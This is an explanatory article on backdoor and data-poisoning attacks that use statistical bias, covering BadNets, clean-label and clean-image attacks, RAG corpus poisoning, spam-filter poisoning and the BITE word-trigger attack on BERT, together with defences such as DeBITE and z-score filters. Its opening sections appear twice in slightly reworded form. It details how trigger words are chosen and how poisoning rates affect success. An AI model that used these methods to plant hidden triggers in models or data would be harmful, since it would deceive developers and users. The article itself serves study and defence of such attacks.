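# Backdoor attacks through statistical bias in training and retrieval data

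## What a backdoor is and how a data bias can act as one

A backdoor is a learned rule that changes a machine-learning model's output when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Attackers usually plant the rule by data poisoning, which means changing a model's data to change its behaviour. In the best-known attacks the trigger is a visible mark such as a sticker, but it can also be a statistical bias, a skew in how often features, labels or viewpoints occur together in a dataset. If a harmless word appears far more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones, a model trained on those reviews may treat the word as a sign of praise. Anyone who knows this could then add the word to a review to make the model more likely to classify it as positive.

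Few developers produce all of their own data, which gives attackers an opening. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how dataset builders collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. Companies also buy labels from contractors and download networks trained by others.

### The parts of an attack

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a road-sign classifier. They used Faster R-CNN, an object-recognition network, and a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of stop-sign images, labelled those copies "speed limit" and trained the network on the enlarged dataset.

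The yellow square is the trigger. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, in this case mislabeling a stop sign. The target label is "speed limit", the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs that contain the trigger.

Researchers describe such an attack with a few standard figures. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has changed or added, so 100 altered images in a training set of 10,000 give a rate of 1%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. For the yellow square it was 90.3%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The network with the yellow-square backdoor scored 89.3%, against 90.0% for the same network trained on unpoisoned data. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly higher than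 the unpoisoned network's. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Clean accuracy matters to the attacker because customers check it. A customer will normally test a trained network on held-out images, none of which has a yellow square, and would have no reason to reject it over a loss of 0.7 percentage points. This test would catch cruder poisoning. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaboratively trained models in which a poisoning rate of 10% caused one class to be misclassified 99% of the time, a fault that any validation set would expose. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish backdoor attacks from other poisoning by timing. In a backdoor attack, the attacker must act during training, to plant the rule, and again at test time, to supply the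 trigger, whereas other poisoning requires action only during training.

The rule can be partly located inside the network. In a version of the attack that made the network assign signs with the trigger to random wrong classes, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the square was in the picture. Training had produced this trigger detector without any change to the network's architecture.

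### Changing labels, images or neither

The road-sign attack altered both the pictures and their labels. An attacker may have access to only one of these, or may want to avoid the suspicion that wrong labels attract.

A clean-label attack alters inputs but keeps their correct labels. With road signs, the attacker would put yellow squares only on pictures that really show speed-limit signs, so a person checking the labels would find no errors. The drawback for the attacker is that the network can classify these pictures correctly from the signs alone. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) accordingly describes clean-label attacks as needing higher poisoning rates and still succeeding less often. However, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a 2023 clean-label method that achieved high success at very small poisoning rates.

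A clean-image attack, by contrast, changes the labels and leaves the images untouched. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes a company that collects its own photographs and pays an outside firm to label them. A dishonest labeller cannot add anything to the pictures but can look for a feature that some of them already share. In the paper's example, the labeller gives every photograph taken on a cloudy day the attacker's target label, and the model may learn to associate cloudiness with that label. Cloudiness is then a natural trigger, meaning a trigger that already occurs in ordinary data. Because ordinary pictures can activate a natural trigger by accident, the paper reports separate success rates for images that have the feature naturally and images that an attacker has edited to have it.

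Some data shape a system's answers without being used in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection, the retrieval corpus, and gives the results to a language model before the model answers. The search usually depends on a query encoder, a model that turns a question into a vector, or list of numbers, so that the system can find documents with similar vectors. An attacker can poison the encoder's training examples, which may plant a learned rule in it. An attacker can also add documents to the corpus, which changes what the language model receives without changing any model.

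### Why training learns a planted correlation

Training looks for the parameters $\Theta$ that make a network's predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Gu and colleagues write this as

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $S$ training inputs, $z_i$ is its label, $F_{\Theta}(x_i)$ is the network's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$, the loss, grows as the prediction departs from the label. The sum contains inputs and labels and nothing else. It has no term for who supplied an example or for whether a feature has any bearing on what the label means. A rule linking yellow squares to "speed limit" lowers the loss on the attacker's images. If a photographer happened to take most of the speed-limit signs under grey skies, a rule linking grey skies to "speed limit" would lower the loss in just the same way. The second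 rule rests on a spurious correlation, an association that predicts the label in the data but has no bearing on what the label means. So does the first, except that somebody put the correlation there on purpose.

A small case shows how much a classifier can gain from such a rule. Take 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples, and put a red mark on 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. There are now 900 red positives and 100 red negatives, so a red example is positive 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

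$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

Suppose that a classifier could use only the red mark to make its predictions. If it ignored the mark, it could do no better than predict 50% for every example, and its average cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) would be about 0.69. If it predicted 90% for examples with the mark and 10% for the others, the loss would fall to about 0.33. The losses would be the same if the mark were instead a hat that 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives happened to be wearing.

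How well the mark predicts the label also depends on the classes being equal in size. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, the same marking rates give 90 red positives and 90 red negatives, so a red example is positive only half the time. That is still five times the base rate of 10%, so the mark is still worth learning. A real classifier also uses the rest of the image, so the mark helps most when the rest leaves the label in doubt. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* points out that images with the feature but a different label weaken the shortcut.

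### The red and blue marks

Wu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor for Debias*, measured how closely a planted correlation matches a natural one in trained networks. They put a trigger on 5% of the training images in two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), and changed the labels of a share of those marked images to the target label. They varied that share, which is close to 100% in an ordinary backdoor, and ran each setting five times. As the share rose, the gap between the network's accuracy on marked and unmarked images grew gradually. The strength of this sort of backdoor can therefore vary by degrees, like the bias a model learns from an unbalanced dataset.

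The main comparison used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "Male", "Young", "Gray Hair" and "Attractive". These attributes are unevenly distributed. For instance, fewer of the men than the women wear lipstick, and a network trained to recognise lipstick makes many of its mistakes on men.

For each attribute, Wu and colleagues calculated the share of males among the faces with the attribute and among those without it. In each group, they put a red mark on a randomly chosen share of the faces equal to the group's male share, and a blue mark on the rest. Red thus had the same statistical relation to the label as "male" had, but within each group the colour of the mark was independent of the person's sex. They repeated the procedure with "Young" in place of "Male". After dropping attributes such as beards, which make no sense for a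 comparison of the sexes, they had 67 classification tasks. They changed no labels, so the marking was clean-label in form.

They scored each network with two measures. Both use the true positive rate (TPR), the share of positive examples that the network classifies as positive, and the true negative rate (TNR), the same for negatives, calculated separately for two groups 0 and 1:

$$\text{Odds} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|TPR_0 - TPR_1| + |TNR_0 - TNR_1|\right)$$

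$$\text{EAcc} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(TPR_0 + TPR_1 + TNR_0 + TNR_1\right)$$

Odds measures bias, and a score of zero means that the network performs equally well on both groups. EAcc measures accuracy, giving the groups equal weight. If a network correctly identifies 80% of the positives and 90% of the negatives among women, and 60% of the positives and 80% of the negatives among men, its Odds score is 15 and its EAcc is 77.5.

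Wu and colleagues plotted the scores for red against blue faces next to the scores for male against female (or young against old) faces and describe the two kinds of bias as "very similar". They give no summary statistic for the match, so readers have to judge it from the plotted points.

If a planted bias acts like a natural one, the two should also be able to cancel each other out. To test this, they put blue marks on men and red marks on women in the test images, since red stood in for "male" and blue for "female". For the attribute "Attractive", the reported Odds score between men and women fell from 25.83 to 2.79, while EAcc rose from 75.92 to 77.95. Between young and old faces, Odds fell from 20.18 to 4.69 with almost no change in EAcc. However, the paper later reports identical figures for a different model, a student trained to imitate the outputs of a teacher model (distillation),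 so it is unclear which of the two models produced them.

A separate test of the teacher, the network trained on the marked faces, is better evidence. On "Attractive", its EAcc on men was 79.5 with a blue mark and 64.7 with a red one. On women it was 77.2 with red and 63.6 with blue. So a small block of colour lowered the network's score by about 14 points when it reinforced the existing bias. The scores of a network trained without marks changed by less than half a point. The pattern was less consistent for "Gray Hair", where red marks gave the higher score for both men and women.

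Wu and colleagues also varied the share of red marks in each class from 0 to 100%, and the planted bias offset the natural one best when the two were about equally strong. The results support the claim that correlations of similar strength change a network's errors by similar amounts, whatever their origin. They don't show whether the network encodes both biases in the same way. I doubt it does, because a coloured block is much simpler than the visual differences between men and women.

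## What a backdoor is and how a data bias can act as one

A backdoor is a learned rule that changes a machine-learning model's output when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and otherwise leaves the model's behaviour normal. Attackers usually plant the rule by data poisoning, which means changing a model's data to change its behaviour. In the best-known attacks the trigger is a visible mark such as a sticker, but it can also be a statistical bias, a skew in how often features, labels or viewpoints occur together in a dataset. For example, if a harmless word appears far more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones, a model trained on those reviews may treat the word as a sign of praise. Anyone who knows this could then use the word to steer the model.

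Attackers can plant backdoors because few developers produce all of their own data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how dataset builders collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. Companies also buy labels from contractors and download networks that other people have trained.

### The parts of an attack

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a road-sign classifier. They used Faster R-CNN, an object-recognition network, and a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of stop-sign images, labelled those copies "speed limit" and trained the network on the enlarged dataset.

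The yellow square is the trigger. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, in this case mislabeling a stop sign. "Speed limit" is the target label, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs containing the trigger.

Researchers describe such an attack with a few standard measures. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has changed or added, so 100 altered images in a training set of 10,000 make a rate of 1%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's intended output, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. With the yellow square as the trigger, it was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the same network trained on unpoisoned data. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, it was 90.2%, slightly higher than for the unpoisoned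 network. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Clean accuracy matters to the attacker because customers check it. A customer will normally test a trained network on held-out images, none of which has a yellow square, and a loss of 0.7 percentage points is no reason to reject the network. Gu and colleagues cite a cruder, earlier attack on collaboratively trained models, in which a poisoning rate of 10% caused one class to be misclassified 99% of the time, which a validation set would expose. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish backdoor attacks from other poisoning because a backdoor attack needs one step at training, to plant the rule, and another at test time, when the trigger appears, whereas other poisoning needs only the training step.

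The rule is also visible in the network's neuron activity. In a version of the attack that made the network assign signs with the trigger to random wrong classes, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the square was in the picture. The network had learned to detect the trigger without any change to its architecture.

### Changing labels, images or neither

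The road-sign attack altered both the pictures and their labels. An attacker may have access to only one of these, or may want to avoid the suspicion that wrong labels attract.

A clean-label attack alters inputs but leaves their correct labels in place. With road signs, the attacker would put yellow squares only on pictures that show speed-limit signs, and a person checking the labels would find no errors. But because each picture also contains a genuine speed-limit sign, the network can classify it correctly without using the square. This weakens the attack, and *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks as needing higher poisoning rates for lower success. However, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a clean-label method from 2023 that achieved high success at very small poisoning rates.

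A clean-image attack changes labels and leaves the images untouched. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* considers a company that collects its own photographs and pays an outside firm to label them. A dishonest labeller cannot alter the pictures but can look for a feature that some of them already share. In the paper's example, every photograph from a cloudy day carries the attacker's target label, and the model may learn to assign that label to cloudy scenes. Cloudiness is then a natural trigger, meaning a trigger that already occurs in ordinary data. Because ordinary pictures can set off a natural trigger by accident, the paper uses one success rate for images that have the feature naturally and another for images that an attacker has edited to have it.

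Some data shape a system's answers without being used in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection, the retrieval corpus, and gives the results to a language model before it answers. The search usually depends on a query encoder, a model that turns a question into a vector, or list of numbers. The system then looks for documents with similar vectors. An attacker who poisons the encoder's training examples may plant a learned rule in the encoder. Adding documents to the corpus instead changes what the language model receives without altering any model.

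### Why training learns a planted correlation

Training looks for the parameters $\Theta$ that make a network's predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Gu and colleagues write this as

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $S$ training inputs, $z_i$ is its label, $F_{\Theta}(x_i)$ is the network's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$, the loss, grows as the prediction departs from the label. The sum contains inputs and labels and nothing else. It has no term for who supplied an example or for whether a feature has any bearing on what the label means. A rule linking yellow squares to "speed limit" lowers the loss on the attacker's images. If a photographer happened to take most of the speed-limit signs under grey skies, a rule linking grey skies to "speed limit" would lower the loss in just the same way. Both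 rules rest on a spurious correlation, an association that predicts the label in the data but has no bearing on what the label means. The only difference is that somebody planted the yellow squares on purpose.

A small case shows how much a classifier can gain from such a rule. Take 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples, and put a red mark on 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. There are now 900 red positives and 100 red negatives, so a red example is positive 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

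$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

Suppose a classifier could use only the red mark to make its predictions. If it ignored the mark, the best it could do would be to predict a 50% chance of a positive label for every example, giving an average cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) of about 0.69. If it predicted 90% for examples with the mark and 10% for the others, the loss would fall to about 0.33. The losses would be the same if the mark were replaced by a hat that 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives happened to be wearing.

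The equal class sizes matter. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, the same marking rates give 90 red positives and 90 red negatives, so a red example is positive only half the time. That is still five times the base rate of 10%, so the mark remains worth learning. A real classifier also has the rest of the image, so the mark helps most when the rest leaves the label in doubt. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* points out that images that have the feature but keep a different label weaken the shortcut.

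### The red and blue marks

In *Backdoor for Debias*, Wu, He and colleagues (2023) measured how closely a planted correlation matches a natural one in trained networks. They began with two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). They put a trigger on 5% of the training images and changed the labels of a share of those images to the target label. That share is close to 100% in an ordinary backdoor, but they varied it, ran each setting five times, and compared the network's accuracy on marked and unmarked images. The accuracy gap grew gradually as the share rose. A backdoor of this sort can therefore vary in strength, as can the bias a model picks up from a lopsided dataset.

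Their main comparison used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "Male", "Young", "Gray Hair" and "Attractive". Many of these attributes are correlated. For example, fewer of the men than the women wear lipstick, and a network trained to recognise lipstick misclassifies many men.

For each attribute, Wu and colleagues calculated the share of male faces among those with the attribute and among those without it. In each group, they put a red mark on a random selection of faces equal to that group's male share and a blue mark on the rest. Red thus had the same statistical relation to the label as "male" had, but within each group the colour of the mark was unrelated to the person's sex. They also ran the procedure with "Young" in place of "Male". After dropping attributes such as beards, which make no sense for a comparison of the sexes,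 they had 67 classification tasks. They changed no labels, so the marking was clean-label in form.

They scored each network with two measures. Both use the true positive rate (TPR), the share of positive examples that the network classifies as positive, and the true negative rate (TNR), the same for negatives, with separate values for two groups 0 and 1:

$$\text{Odds} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|TPR_0 - TPR_1| + |TNR_0 - TNR_1|\right)$$

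$$\text{EAcc} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(TPR_0 + TPR_1 + TNR_0 + TNR_1\right)$$

Odds measures bias, and a score of zero means that both rates are the same for the two groups. EAcc measures accuracy with the groups weighted equally. If a network finds 80% of the positives and 90% of the negatives among women, and 60% of the positives and 80% of the negatives among men, its Odds score is 15 and its EAcc is 77.5.

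Wu and colleagues plotted the bias from the marks against the bias from the dataset, task by task, and describe the two as "very similar". They give no summary statistic, so readers have to judge the similarity from the scatter plot.

If a planted bias acts like a natural one, the two should also be able to cancel each other out. The next experiment tested this. Since red stood in for "male" and blue for "female", the test images had blue marks added to men and red marks added to women. For the attribute "Attractive", the reported Odds score between men and women fell from 25.83 to 2.79, while EAcc rose from 75.92 to 77.95. With age as the bias, Odds fell from 20.18 to 4.69 with almost no change in EAcc. However, the paper later reports the same figures for a student model produced by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.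 It is unclear which of the two models produced these results.

A separate test of the teacher, the network trained on the marked faces, is better evidence. On "Attractive", its EAcc on men was 79.5 with a blue mark and 64.7 with a red one. On women it was 77.2 with red and 63.6 with blue. A small block of colour therefore lowered the score by about 14 points when it pushed in the same direction as the existing bias. The scores of a network trained without marks changed by less than half a point. The pattern was less consistent for "Gray Hair", where red marks gave the higher score for both men and women. The student was trained without marked images, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it does not rely on the marks, yet its score on men was 79.8 with blue and 73.4 with red.

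In tests that varied the share of red marks in each class from 0 to 100%, the planted bias offset the natural one best when the two were about equally strong. These results support the claim that correlations of similar strength change a network's errors by similar amounts, whatever their origin. They don't show that the network encodes those correlations in the same way, and it may not, because a coloured block in a corner is much simpler to detect than the visual differences between men and women.

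### Three meanings of "bias attack"

"Bias" can mean lopsided data or the unfair treatment of people, and researchers have used "bias attack" for methods that work quite differently.

Sometimes a statistical bias is the trigger. The attacker makes a word, or an overall property of an image such as its contrast, occur mostly with the target label, and later supplies inputs that have it. The payload may be unrelated to fairness, such as a wrong rating for a film review.

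The payload is sometimes a social bias, meaning systematically worse or stereotyped treatment of a group of people. The trigger can be anything, including an ordinary word in a question to a RAG system. This is a backdoor because the system behaves normally without the trigger. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues mention a 2020 poisoning attack that has no trigger and lowers fairness across a whole population. They class it with the attacks that act only at training.

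The term also applies, but only loosely, to a skewed document collection. If someone fills a retrieval corpus with one-sided articles about a company, everyone who asks about that company may get a one-sided answer. The topic of the question acts as a trigger, but it is also the subject the attacker wants to distort. No model has learned a rule, so deleting the articles removes the effect.

### Spam filters and word counts

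Poisoning by statistical bias is older than deep learning. Gu and colleagues trace attacks on machine learning back to statistical spam filters. Several of these attacks appeared in 2004, when most widely used spam products had a filter that learned from the user's own mail.

A Bayesian spam filter keeps counts for every word. From them it works out $P(t \mid S)$, the share of spam messages that contain the word $t$, and $P(t \mid L)$, the share of legitimate ones. The probability that a message containing the word is spam is then

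$$P(S \mid t) = \frac{P(t \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(t \mid S)\,P(S) + P(t \mid L)\,P(L)}$$

This is the same calculation as for the red mark, but with a word instead of the mark. The filter combines the values for all the words in a message into one score.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tried to corrupt those counts. They took a benchmark of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams and added about 100 random words to each spam, drawn from a list of the 1,000 most common words in English. If a word on the list occurs in 10% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam, and there is as much spam as legitimate mail, a message with that word is spam about 9% of the time. Adding 100 random words gives each word on the list roughly a one-in-ten chance of landing in any given spam. This raises the 9% to about 50%, so the word no longer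 helps distinguish spam from legitimate mail.

The attack made the filter classify more legitimate messages as spam. Precision, the share of messages classified as spam that were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, while the filter still caught practically all the spam. A version of the filter that discarded uninformative words did better, but its precision still fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. The damage was easy to see in the filter's tables. In a legitimate message that Stern and colleagues examined, the probabilities of the injected words had jumped, while those of the other words had not changed. This was data poisoning but not a backdoor, because it affected ordinary mail without any special trigger.

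The other well-known attacks of 2004 altered the incoming spam and left the victim's training data alone. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls two that he had presented at a conference at MIT. Adding random words got only 0.04% of the modified spams delivered. Tracking which messages a user had received revealed words that got spam through, but it took 10,000 emails to one person. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added common English words to a short spam and tried it on two filters. With 100 added words, SpamBayes passed 943 of 1,000 copies as legitimate, while CRM114 passed none. Graham-Cumming writes that 50 words were enough to get a spam past SpamBayes, but this is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past, because the filter rated 984 copies "unsure" and none legitimate.

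Attacks on the counts themselves looked hard to carry out. Stern and colleagues thought their attack would need all the most active spammers to cooperate, and that a filter with a long history of clean mail would shift only slowly. In 2006 Graham-Cumming tested another way of distorting the counts, on a filter that retrained itself on everything it received. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams delivered. Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he had not seen spammers use the kind of attack he had helped describe four years earlier.

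He was responding to a stronger result. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless for most users by controlling 1% of its training messages. That percentage understates how much text they added, because each message contained a whole dictionary. At 2%, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training set. Their second attack came closer to a backdoor. It used spam containing words that the attacker expected in one particular legitimate email, such as the names of a rival bidder's company, products and staff. After training on that spam, the filter was likely to block the rival's bid. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the attack still changed the classification of 60% of the targeted emails.

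## Words made to favour one label, and the counts that reveal them

The early attacks on spam filters distorted word counts, mostly to make the filters less accurate, but the same technique can plant a backdoor in a text classifier. The simplest method is to insert a rare word or a fixed sentence into some training examples and give those examples the target label. Classifiers learn such a trigger easily, but anyone who reads the data may notice the nonsense word or repeated sentence. *BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2022) instead spreads the trigger over many ordinary words. The attack can make words such as "also" and "perhaps" more common in positive film reviews while leaving every label correct. An attacker who adds several of these words to a negative review may then get the model to classify it as positive.

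### Measuring how far a word leans

Both the attacker and the defender need to measure how strongly a word is associated with a label. A plain percentage is a poor measure. A word that occurs in only two reviews, both positive, is "100% positive", but this could easily be chance. Yan and colleagues use the z-score, which Gardner and colleagues had applied in 2021 to accidental correlations in language datasets:

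$$z(w) = \frac{\hat{p}(\text{target} \mid w) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f[w]}}$$

Here $f[w]$ is the number of training examples that contain the word $w$, and $f_{\text{target}}[w]$ is the number of those examples that have the target label. The share of the word's examples with that label is $\hat{p}(\text{target} \mid w) = f_{\text{target}}[w]/f[w]$. For a word with no connection to the label, the expected share is $p_0 = n_{\text{target}}/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $n_{\text{target}}$ is the number with the target label.

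The top of the fraction is the gap between the two shares. The bottom is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance would produce for a word with that many occurrences. A z-score of 2 means the gap is twice that typical size.

The following numbers are an illustration, not an experimental result. Suppose that half of the reviews in a dataset are positive, and that a word occurs in 200 reviews, 110 of them positive. Its share is 0.55, so

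$$z = \frac{0.55-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/200}} \approx 1.4$$

About one in six words with no connection to the label would score at least this far from zero by chance. An attacker now adds the word to 69 more positive reviews, which is 1% of 6,920, the number of training reviews in the film dataset that Yan and colleagues used. The word now occurs in 269 reviews, 179 of them positive, and

$$z = \frac{0.665-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/269}} \approx 5.4$$

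A given word would get a score this extreme by chance less than once in ten million tries. Yet 99% of the dataset is unchanged, and the 69 altered reviews are still positive.

### How BITE selects words

BITE builds its list of trigger words one at a time. A language model that predicts missing words first finds places in the target-label examples where a new word could fit. For each candidate word, the algorithm calculates the highest z-score the word could reach if inserted everywhere it fits. It then inserts the word with the highest of these scores and repeats the calculation on the altered text. It stops when no remaining word could reach a positive score.

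BITE is a clean-label attack, which simplifies this search. It changes only examples that already have the target label, so the number of examples with other labels that contain the word stays fixed. Adding the word to another target-label example that lacks it therefore raises the word's z-score, and the algorithm only has to count how many insertions are possible. To use the backdoor, the attacker goes through the list of trigger words in order and adds those that fit the input.

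Yan and colleagues published part of the word list for film reviews at a poisoning rate of 5%. Before the attack, "also" occurred in 67 positive reviews and 27 negative ones. The algorithm inserted it 124 times, which raised its z-score to 10.5. "Perhaps" leaned slightly negative at first, with 4 positive and 7 negative occurrences, and 137 insertions raised its z-score to 10.5 too. The attack can therefore strengthen an existing bias or create a new one. The full list has 6,390 words, but many have very little effect. "Writer", near the bottom, occurred 11 times in positive reviews and 10 times in negative ones, and the algorithm never inserted it.

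Several words that each weakly favour a label can together replace one that strongly favours it. In the illustration above, the word ended up in 179 positive reviews and 90 negative ones, odds of about 2 to 1. If a classifier multiplied the odds for each word, roughly as a Bayesian spam filter does, four such words would give odds of about 16 to 1. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, but Yan and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. A longer list of words also makes it more likely that some of them will fit any given input.

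### Success rates and human ratings

The main experiments used BERT-Base, a language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt for classification. Yan and colleagues trained it on four datasets and poisoned 1% of the examples in each:

- SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The target label was "positive".
- HateSpeech has 7,703 forum posts, and the target label was "clean", meaning not hateful.
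- Tweet has 3,257 tweets in four emotion classes, and the target label was "anger".
- TREC has 4,952 questions, sorted into six classes by the kind of answer they need. The target label was "abbreviation".

They compared BITE with two earlier attacks that rewrite whole sentences. The Style attack uses a model to rewrite text in the style of the Bible, and the style is the trigger. The Syntactic attack, also known as Hidden Killer, rewrites sentences to fit a rare grammatical template that starts with a subordinate clause. In these experiments, both were clean-label attacks, like BITE.

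The attack success rates on BERT-Base were as follows, in per cent:

| Dataset | Style | Syntactic | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17.0 | 30.9 | 62.8 |
| HateSpeech | 55.3 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Tweet | 20.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 |

On TREC, with BERT-Large, the rates were 13.4% for Style, 33.5% for Syntactic and 53.8% for BITE. BITE was well ahead on three of the four datasets, but on HateSpeech its lead over the Syntactic attack was smaller than the variation between training runs. Clean accuracy did not reveal the attack, since BITE changed it by at most half a point on all four datasets.

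These results are for an attacker who can count words in the whole training set. Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees only the examples they contribute. BITE's success rate on SST-2 then fell from 62.8% to 32.3%, about the same as the Syntactic attack's, and on HateSpeech and Tweet it fell below the Syntactic attack's. Much of BITE's advantage therefore comes from knowing which words are already associated with the target label. Attackers can also strengthen an attack by choosing carefully which examples to poison. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) found that older attacks generally had higher success rates than BITE when the poisoned examples were chosen this way.

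Yan and colleagues also rated the altered SST-2 text:

| Measure | Style | Syntactic | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (0 to 1, higher is more natural) | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Suspicion (0 to 1, lower is harder to spot) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Similarity to the original meaning (1 to 3) | 2.11 | 1.84 | 2.21 |
| Share of texts that keep their original label | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The naturalness score came from a grammar classifier and the other three from people. For the suspicion score, five online workers tried to pick out 50 altered sentences mixed with 150 unaltered ones. This score is a macro F1, which averages how well the workers identified each kind of sentence. Tossing a coin for each sentence would give about 0.47, so the workers did somewhat better than chance against BITE. The Style attack produced the most natural text and was the hardest to spot, but it was the least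 effective.

Human raters judged that about a fifth of BITE's altered test reviews no longer had their original label (bottom row of the table), which affects how to read the success rates. If an edit turns a negative review into a mildly positive one, a classifier that labels it positive is right, but the result still counts as a success for the attack. One published example comes close to this. The original review called a film a "thoroughly unpleasant experience". BITE's version still calls it trashy and exploitative, but ends with "deeply emotionally charged film", which could be praise. The Syntactic attack turned the same review into "When he found it, it was unpleasant."

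### Deleting suspicious words

Anyone with the training set can calculate the same z-scores, and Yan and colleagues used them to build a defence called DeBITE. It calculates each word's z-score for every label and keeps the highest, so the defender does not need to know the target label. It then deletes every word with a score above 3 from the training data and keeps the rest of each example. Yan and colleagues chose the threshold based on how much clean accuracy they were prepared to lose.

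They tested DeBITE on SST-2 at a poisoning rate of 5%, with these results in per cent:

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 31.5 | 27.9 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Syntactic | 49.9 | 33.9 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| BITE | 66.2 | 56.7 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

DeBITE worked better against the Syntactic attack than against BITE, the attack it was designed for. BITE still succeeded more than half the time after DeBITE had deleted every high-scoring word. This may be because BITE uses a long list of trigger words. Words with scores below 3 stay in the data, and many weak correlations can add up. Some of the remaining successes may also be reviews that were no longer negative.

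The other defences did little better. CUBE, which looks for training examples with unusual internal representations, left all three success rates unchanged. Yan and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples stand out in this way only when their labels are wrong. ONION deletes words that make a sentence improbable. It lowered BITE's success rate to 60.3% but raised those of the other two attacks, and it reduced clean accuracy by between 3 and 4 points. RAP, which checks how much a prediction changes when the input does, did best against Style, holding that attack's success rate to 26.7%.

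### Filtering out whole examples

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used the z-score to remove training examples instead of individual words. They treat a backdoor as an unusually strong spurious correlation between a label and some simple feature of the text. Their method needs only the dataset, without a trained model or a set of clean examples.

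They calculated z-scores for two kinds of feature. One is the presence of a word, which the Z-Token filter uses. The other is the path to a word in a parse tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar that a program called a parser produces. Each word sits at the end of a branch, and the path to it might run from the whole sentence to a noun phrase, then to an adjective phrase and finally to an adverb. The Z-Tree filter counts how often each path occurs with each label. Z-Seq applies Z-Tree and then Z-Token.

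All three filters flag features whose z-scores lie about 18 standard deviations or more from the average z-score in the dataset, then discard the training examples in which such a feature occurs with the suspicious label. DeBITE's threshold is on a different scale because it applies directly to each word's z-score.

He and colleagues tested Z-Seq on BERT-Base with three attacks: a text version of BadNets, which inserted rare, meaningless words such as "cf" and "mb"; InsertSent, which inserted a fixed sentence; and the Syntactic attack. Each poisoned 20% of the training data and changed labels to the target label where necessary, so the planted correlations were much stronger than in the tests of DeBITE. The datasets were a larger version of SST-2 with 67,349 examples, OLID (offensive tweets), AG News (news stories in four subject areas) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question).

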